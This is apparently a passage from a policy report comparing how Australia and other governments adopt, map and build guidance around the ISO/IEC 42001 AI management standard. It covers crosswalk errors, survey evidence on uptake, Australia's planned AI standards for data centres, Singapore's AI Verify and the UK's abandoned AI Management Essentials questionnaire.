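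The method often fails because the crosswalk is unreliable. At least 21 of its 116 rows contain an action number that does not exist in the centre's edition. These include all twelve rows for guardrail 6, on telling people about AI. Most of those twelve point to actions 4.2.1 and 4.2.2, but the actions in section 4.2 are numbered 4.1.2 to 4.1.7. Elsewhere the crosswalk seems to follow an earlier draft in which supply chains and training were in the opposite order. That would explain why the row for action 8.1.3, on dividing responsibilities with a supplier, points to an action on staff training.

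Losing the references may not matter to a company that only wants practical advice, and the shorter text is easier to read. But a company that plans to seek certification can no longer see which clauses its existing work might satisfy, so it has to make the comparison itself or pay someone to do it.

### Rules for federal agencies

The federal government has separate rules for its own use of AI, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists in the National AI Plan. The Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government covers transparency, accountability and oversight. The Protective Security Policy Framework has requirements for authorising AI systems. Under a plan for the public service released in November 2025, every agency will have a chief AI officer, and the government will track and report on agencies' use of AI. The National AI Plan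 does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 when it describes these rules.

### Evidence of uptake

The main evidence on what Australian organisations do comes from the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the research firm Fifth Quadrant. According to the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's summary, the 2025 edition, published that August, put 12 per cent of organisations in the "Leading" category for responsible AI practices. The summary describes this as up 4 per cent on 2024, presumably meaning four percentage points, from 8 per cent. It also reports that 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about the ethical performance of their AI, but only 29 per cent had implemented the relevant practices. Confidence in responsible AI fell among organisations with 20 to 99 employees.

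The index cannot show that the VAISS caused the rise in the Leading category. Organisations had other reasons to improve, such as growing use of AI, demands from customers and the prospect of mandatory guardrails. Separating these causes would require comparing organisations that used the VAISS with similar ones that did not. The rise might also be partly due to chance. The centre's summary gives no sample size, but if each survey had covered 400 randomly chosen organisations, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, as large as the change.

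The figures of 78 and 29 per cent are also identical to those that Bloch and Orban reported from the 2024 index. The gap between what organisations believed and what they did may have stayed the same during the first year of the VAISS, or the centre may have repeated the older figures by mistake. Neither explanation is evidence of progress. The later index also came out two months before the Guidance for AI Adoption, so it does not measure the effect of the new text.

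Counting Australian organisations with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would not settle the question either. Neither the VAISS nor its successor requires certification, so a company could follow every recommendation without being counted. Another company might undergo the certification audit because a foreign customer demanded a certificate, without having read the Australian guidance.

### The "Australian Standards for AI"

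In July 2026 the government returned to legislation, but for a different part of the AI industry. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "a set of Australian Standards for AI" and an Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. A media release with the same title, issued that day by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, described the result as a regulatory framework for large data centres and AI training.

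The "Australian Standards for AI" are easy to confuse with the documents of Standards Australia, such as AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. A technical committee adopted that standard by consensus, and compliance with it is voluntary, whereas the new standards will be legal requirements that the government designs and Parliament enacts. The prime minister mentioned neither Standards Australia nor ISO in the speech.

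Albanese said the law would require the next generation of large data centres to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, and supply at least as much energy as they use. They would also have to minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. These rules build on expectations for data centres that the government announced in March 2026.

The rules for AI training are less settled. Albanese promised that Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists would keep control of their work, including its price. Two days later, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) described copyright reform as unresolved. Federal, state and territory leaders discussed the plan on 26 August. The communiqué in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) confirmed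 that the federal government intended to legislate in early 2027, including on conditions for AI training.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), proposes training conditions on security and safety, investment in local skills and research, and support for creative workers. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported in October that the consultation also covered the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The law could therefore impose some safety duties on developers that train these models in Australia.

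Other reforms may affect more businesses. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that the government released AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July and that a parliamentary committee on AI was appointed a month later. The law firm lists consumer protection, deepfakes and cyber security among the areas where AI-specific reform is possible.

The announced standards would not restore the 2024 proposal for high-risk uses. They would place no duties on the freight company, because it neither runs a large data centre nor trains AI models, even though CV-scanning tools were a leading example of high-risk AI in the 2024 paper. The company can still follow the voluntary guidance for its hiring tool, and must still comply with general law, including anti-discrimination law. From 10 December 2026, new transparency provisions in privacy law will cover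 some automated decisions, and may apply to how the company ranks applicants.

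## How other governments use ISO/IEC 42001

India, Singapore, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have all adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard without changing its requirements, as Australia did. India, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also have accreditation programmes for the companies that issue certificates. Singapore has mapped the standard's controls to its own testing framework, and NIST hosts a similar mapping for the American AI RMF. The British government drafted a free questionnaire based partly on the standard but decided not to publish the questionnaire. New Zealand's guidance for businesses refers readers to ISO standards in general.

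### National standards and accredited certifiers

India's edition came out in July 2024, about five months after Australia's. The Bureau of Indian Standards' catalogue entry, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, classifies the text as identical to the international standard and lists no amendments.

The National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), part of a council that the Indian government and industry set up together, accredits certifiers. Its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires them to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which applies to those that audit AI management systems. Certifiers must use ISO/IEC 42006 to calculate how long each audit should take, taking into account whether the client produces, develops, provides or uses AI.

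The same NABCB accreditation covers audits in all industries, including banks and hospitals. Each certifier defines the technical and legal knowledge its auditors need for a given client. This is flexible, but a customer cannot tell from the accreditation alone whether an auditor knows much about hospitals.

Japan took longer to adopt the standard. The Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry established JIS Q 42001 on 20 August 2025, twenty months after the international text appeared. Translation may explain part of the delay, since India and Australia could reprint the English. The Japanese edition, *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (Japanese Standards Association, 2025), keeps the technical content and structure of the original and uses dotted underlining to mark any explanatory notes not in the original. A minister approves national standards in Japan, unlike in Australia, where a non-government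 body does, but JIS Q 42001 is still voluntary.

ISMS-AC, the accreditation body for Japanese certifiers, assesses both the companies that certify organisations and the bodies that certify individual auditors, according to its *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*. TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced that its Japanese company became the country's first accredited certifier on 14 January 2026. Japan later also adopted ISO/IEC 42006 in JSA's *情報技術－人工知能（AI）－AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026), which the minister established on 20 August 2026.

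In Singapore, the government agency EnterpriseSG leads both the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and accreditation for it. From 2 August to 3 October 2024, it invited public comments on adopting the standard unchanged, and people could read the draft free online and in public libraries (*Enterprise Singapore Calls for Public Comments*, 2024). The Singapore Standards eShop lists the resulting standard, *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024), as current and identical to the international one. The Singapore Accreditation Council began taking applications from certifiers on 17 February 2025 (*Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025).

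BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body, has published two editions of ISO/IEC 42001 and says they have no technical differences. It first issued the text as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The newer edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), is also the European adoption. BSI also certifies organisations, which Standards Australia does not do. UKAS, the national accreditation body, gave BSI its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 after a pilot that examined BSI's technical capability.

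### The NIST crosswalk

The NIST AI RMF describes 72 outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A crosswalk on NIST's website matches every outcome with at least one clause of ISO/IEC 42001 or one entry in the Annex B guidance, which is numbered to match the Annex A controls. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider. NIST warns there that listing a crosswalk does not mean it endorses the other framework or that either framework fully covers the other.

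NIST also requires each crosswalk it lists to use a resource that is free online. ISO/IEC 42001 does not seem to qualify, since ISO charges for it.

The crosswalk cites the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published standard. This causes little trouble because the clause and guidance numbers it uses also exist in the published text. The crosswalk does have some errors, such as the label "Customers" on B.2.2, which covers the AI policy. In August 2025 an American standards committee, INCITS/AI, supplied a revised crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, to replace one that also relied on a final draft. NIST lists no such replacement for the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk.

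The row for Measure 3.3 shows how much a match can leave out. Under this outcome, an organisation has processes for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal a system's results, and uses that feedback in the metrics by which it evaluates the system. NIST's crosswalk matches it with three entries in Annex B:

- B.8.2, on documentation and information for users
- B.8.3, on external reporting
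- B.8.4, on communicating incidents

The control on external reporting fits the first part of the outcome well because it requires a way for interested parties to report adverse impacts. The other two controls mainly concern information that the organisation gives to users, while Measure 3.3 concerns what people tell the organisation. None of the three controls requires an appeal process or the use of complaints in evaluation metrics.

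The freight company from the earlier example could satisfy the control on external reporting with an email address for complaints, even if the manager only logged a rejected driver's message and left the rejection in place. To achieve Measure 3.3, the company would need a way to reconsider the decision and use the result to evaluate the hiring tool. If it reread 20 contested applications and reversed six rejections, for example, it would include the 30 per cent reversal rate in its evaluation.

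The gap is larger in the row for Govern 1.7, which covers the safe retirement of AI systems. The crosswalk matches it only to B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring. The corresponding control in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. A company could do all of these without planning how to switch a system off. The only Annex A control that mentions decommissioning is A.4.6, on documenting staff and their skills, and the crosswalk does not cite it in this row.

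Matched provisions also differ in force. A company that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 must meet its clauses and apply the controls it has judged necessary. The NIST framework has no such requirements, and an organisation can choose which outcomes to pursue. The crosswalk therefore shows only that the two frameworks cover related subjects, and does not prove that a company follows both.

The crosswalk is still useful as an index. A compliance officer who has documented complaints for NIST's framework can quickly find the related controls and compare the wording. The crosswalk is less useful for finding what ISO/IEC 42001 requires beyond the NIST framework, because it starts from NIST's outcomes. It omits clause 4.2, on the needs of interested parties, and clause 8.1, on operational planning.

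### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework for individual AI systems. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the data protection commission launched it as a pilot in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 106 process checks under eleven principles, including transparency, safety and fairness. For each check, a company carries out a process and keeps evidence of it. For example, one transparency check requires an internal policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence. Separate software tools run technical tests.

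AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (June 2024) maps this framework to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers only the Annex A controls, not the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, such as internal audit. It also matches controls in groups. For example, all four controls in A.8, on information for interested parties, share a row with items 1.1 to 1.5 on transparency, so a reader cannot tell which item corresponds to the control on reporting harm.

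Some of the crosswalk's references to AI Verify also appear to be out of date. The foundation revised AI Verify in May 2025 to cover generative AI. The crosswalk cites a section 12 on organisational considerations, which is not among the eleven principles the foundation now lists. It matches the control groups on AI policies, resources and use of AI systems only to that section. It also cites fairness items up to 7.9, while the current list has six fairness checks.

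Combining crosswalks makes the errors worse. Someone could use the NIST table to go from Measure 3.3 to the A.8 controls, and then Singapore's table to go from A.8 to transparency. They would end up matching letting people appeal a decision with having a policy on communicating with consumers. Each step has some basis, but a company that relied on the result could leave out appeals.

Singapore has also worked on how to test AI systems, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announces a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8. The standard would set out common methods for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. This would make results from different companies easier to compare.

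### The United Kingdom's AI Management Essentials

A company that wants to manage AI responsibly has far more advice than it can read. In *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports, an average of about 135 per report, and condensed them into one framework. They write that many organisations lack the time, money and expertise to work through such guidance.

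No company has to follow all 52 reports, so the figure measures the volume of advice rather than its cost to a business. Still, it suggests that another guide can add to the problem unless businesses can read it in place of some existing ones.

The British government tried to reduce that reading with a questionnaire called AI Management Essentials, written mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tested a prototype in three pilots with industry and opened a consultation on 6 November 2024. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials Public Consultation* (2024) says the questions draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the European Union's AI Act. The department planned to add ratings and recommended actions later, and said that completing the questionnaire would not certify a business or prove its compliance.

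The draft has ten sections with 54 multiple-choice questions, counting sub-questions separately. The sections cover a record of AI systems, an AI policy, fairness, impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias, data protection, reporting of problems, and communication with third parties.

The questions cite no clauses, but some of their wording clearly comes from ISO/IEC 42001. Question 4.1.1 asks about effects on "the legal position or life opportunities of individuals", a phrase from Annex B. Question 9.2 asks whether people who report concerns can choose anonymity, confidentiality or both, the same options as in B.3.3. The questionnaire goes further than B.3.3 by asking about reporting by users and outsiders as well as staff. It also suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb for a timely response, a figure taken from the deadline for reporting data breaches under data protection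 law.

The freight company would have scored well on several questions. Its limit on the gap in shortlisting rates defined fairness, and its quarterly comparison was a process for monitoring it. Its manager could have ticked "Yes, for all" on question 3.4, even though the consultant's audit found that nobody had run the last comparison. Question 7.2, on whether a buyer has full records of a supplier's training data, would have helped more. The company would probably have answered no, and might then have asked the supplier for the records.

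DSIT's consultation closed on 29 January 2025. The department analysed 65 responses, most of them favourable. BCS, the professional body for computing, wrote in *AIME AI Management Essentials consultation* that contributors saw the tool as a valuable start for organisations not yet ready for full ISO certification. Other respondents found some questions too technical for small businesses, or pointed out that companies renting AI systems often cannot see how the supplier trained them. Many wanted different routes through the questions for organisations of different sizes and roles.

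The consultation also raised the possibility of requiring government suppliers to complete the questionnaire. An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that this would encourage better practice, but respondents also warned that the requirement could burden small suppliers and would need some form of audit. Such a rule could have given suppliers a commercial reason to complete the questionnaire, without a new law on AI.

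DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (December 2025) states that the department "will not be publishing AIME" and will not require it in procurement. DSIT concluded that the tool was too broad for its different users, and plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. The web version of the response, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, was updated on 6 February 2026.

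Australia received similar complaints about the VAISS and responded with a short version and a longer one. The British decision leaves small businesses without the tool that most respondents welcomed. But it is hard to judge how representative the respondents were, because there were only 65 and the department reports their views in phrases such as "vast majority" without giving numbers.

The planned guidance may also have a weaker link to ISO/IEC 42001. Some respondents asked DSIT to connect the questions explicitly to laws and existing frameworks. The department replied that this would not be appropriate because there are so many and they change so quickly. References need upkeep; Singapore's crosswalk, for example, has outdated numbers. But without references, small businesses that later seek certification would face the same difficulty as users of Australia's Guidance for AI Adoption.

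### New Zealand's guidance for businesses

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) released AI guidance for businesses on 8 July 2025, together with the country's first AI strategy (*Artificial Intelligence strategy and business guidance now available*, 2025). The guidance suggests safeguards that businesses can choose from to suit their circumstances. MBIE's *About this guidance* adds that international standards, such as those from ISO, can provide "useful direction and information". This recommends ISO's work in general and leaves readers to find the relevant standard.

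The more specific recommendation comes from Standards New Zealand, which is part of the ministry. It sells an edition identical to ISO/IEC 42001, *NZS ISO/IEC 42001:2025*, for NZ$274.39 before tax, and promotes the standard in its article *Manage risk and maximise opportunity*. The article argues that AI governance should protect indigenous cultural heritage, for example when software generates artwork, and mentions ISO/IEC 42001 alongside privacy and copyright law as part of the answer.

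ISO/IEC 42001 offers only general help with this. An organisation could identify harm to Māori culture when it assesses effects on groups and societies, but anything more specific has to come from guidance or law. In Australia, for example, the VAISS added Indigenous Data Sovereignty.

### Comparison with Australia

Companies can get independent checks mainly for the adopted standards, which they usually have to buy. With the free guidance and questionnaires, a business judges its own work. A contract could require a supplier to follow any of these documents, so the last column of the table describes their effect when no contract or law requires their use.

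| Case | Form and status | Main audience | Link to ISO/IEC 42001 | Outside checking | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: VAISS | Ten guardrails; replaced in October 2025 | Deployers | 66 endnotes cite clauses, controls or guidance | None | Voluntary |
| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption | Six practices in two versions; current | Beginners, and organisations with mature governance or high-risk uses | General claim of alignment, without a mapping | None | Voluntary |
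| Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Kingdom: national standards | Identical adoptions; current | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Full text | Optional certification | Voluntary |
| United States: NIST crosswalk | Table from Microsoft; based on the final draft | Organisations that use both frameworks | All 72 NIST outcomes matched with clauses or Annex B | None | None |
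| Singapore: AI Verify | Testing framework; updated in May 2025 | Developers, owners and auditors of AI systems | 2024 crosswalk to Annex A only | Optional review by an external auditor | Voluntary |
| United Kingdom: AI Management Essentials | Draft questionnaire; abandoned | Small and medium-sized businesses | One of three sources, with no clause references | None | None |
| New Zealand: business guidance | Advice published in July 2025 | Businesses | General reference to ISO standards | None | Voluntary |
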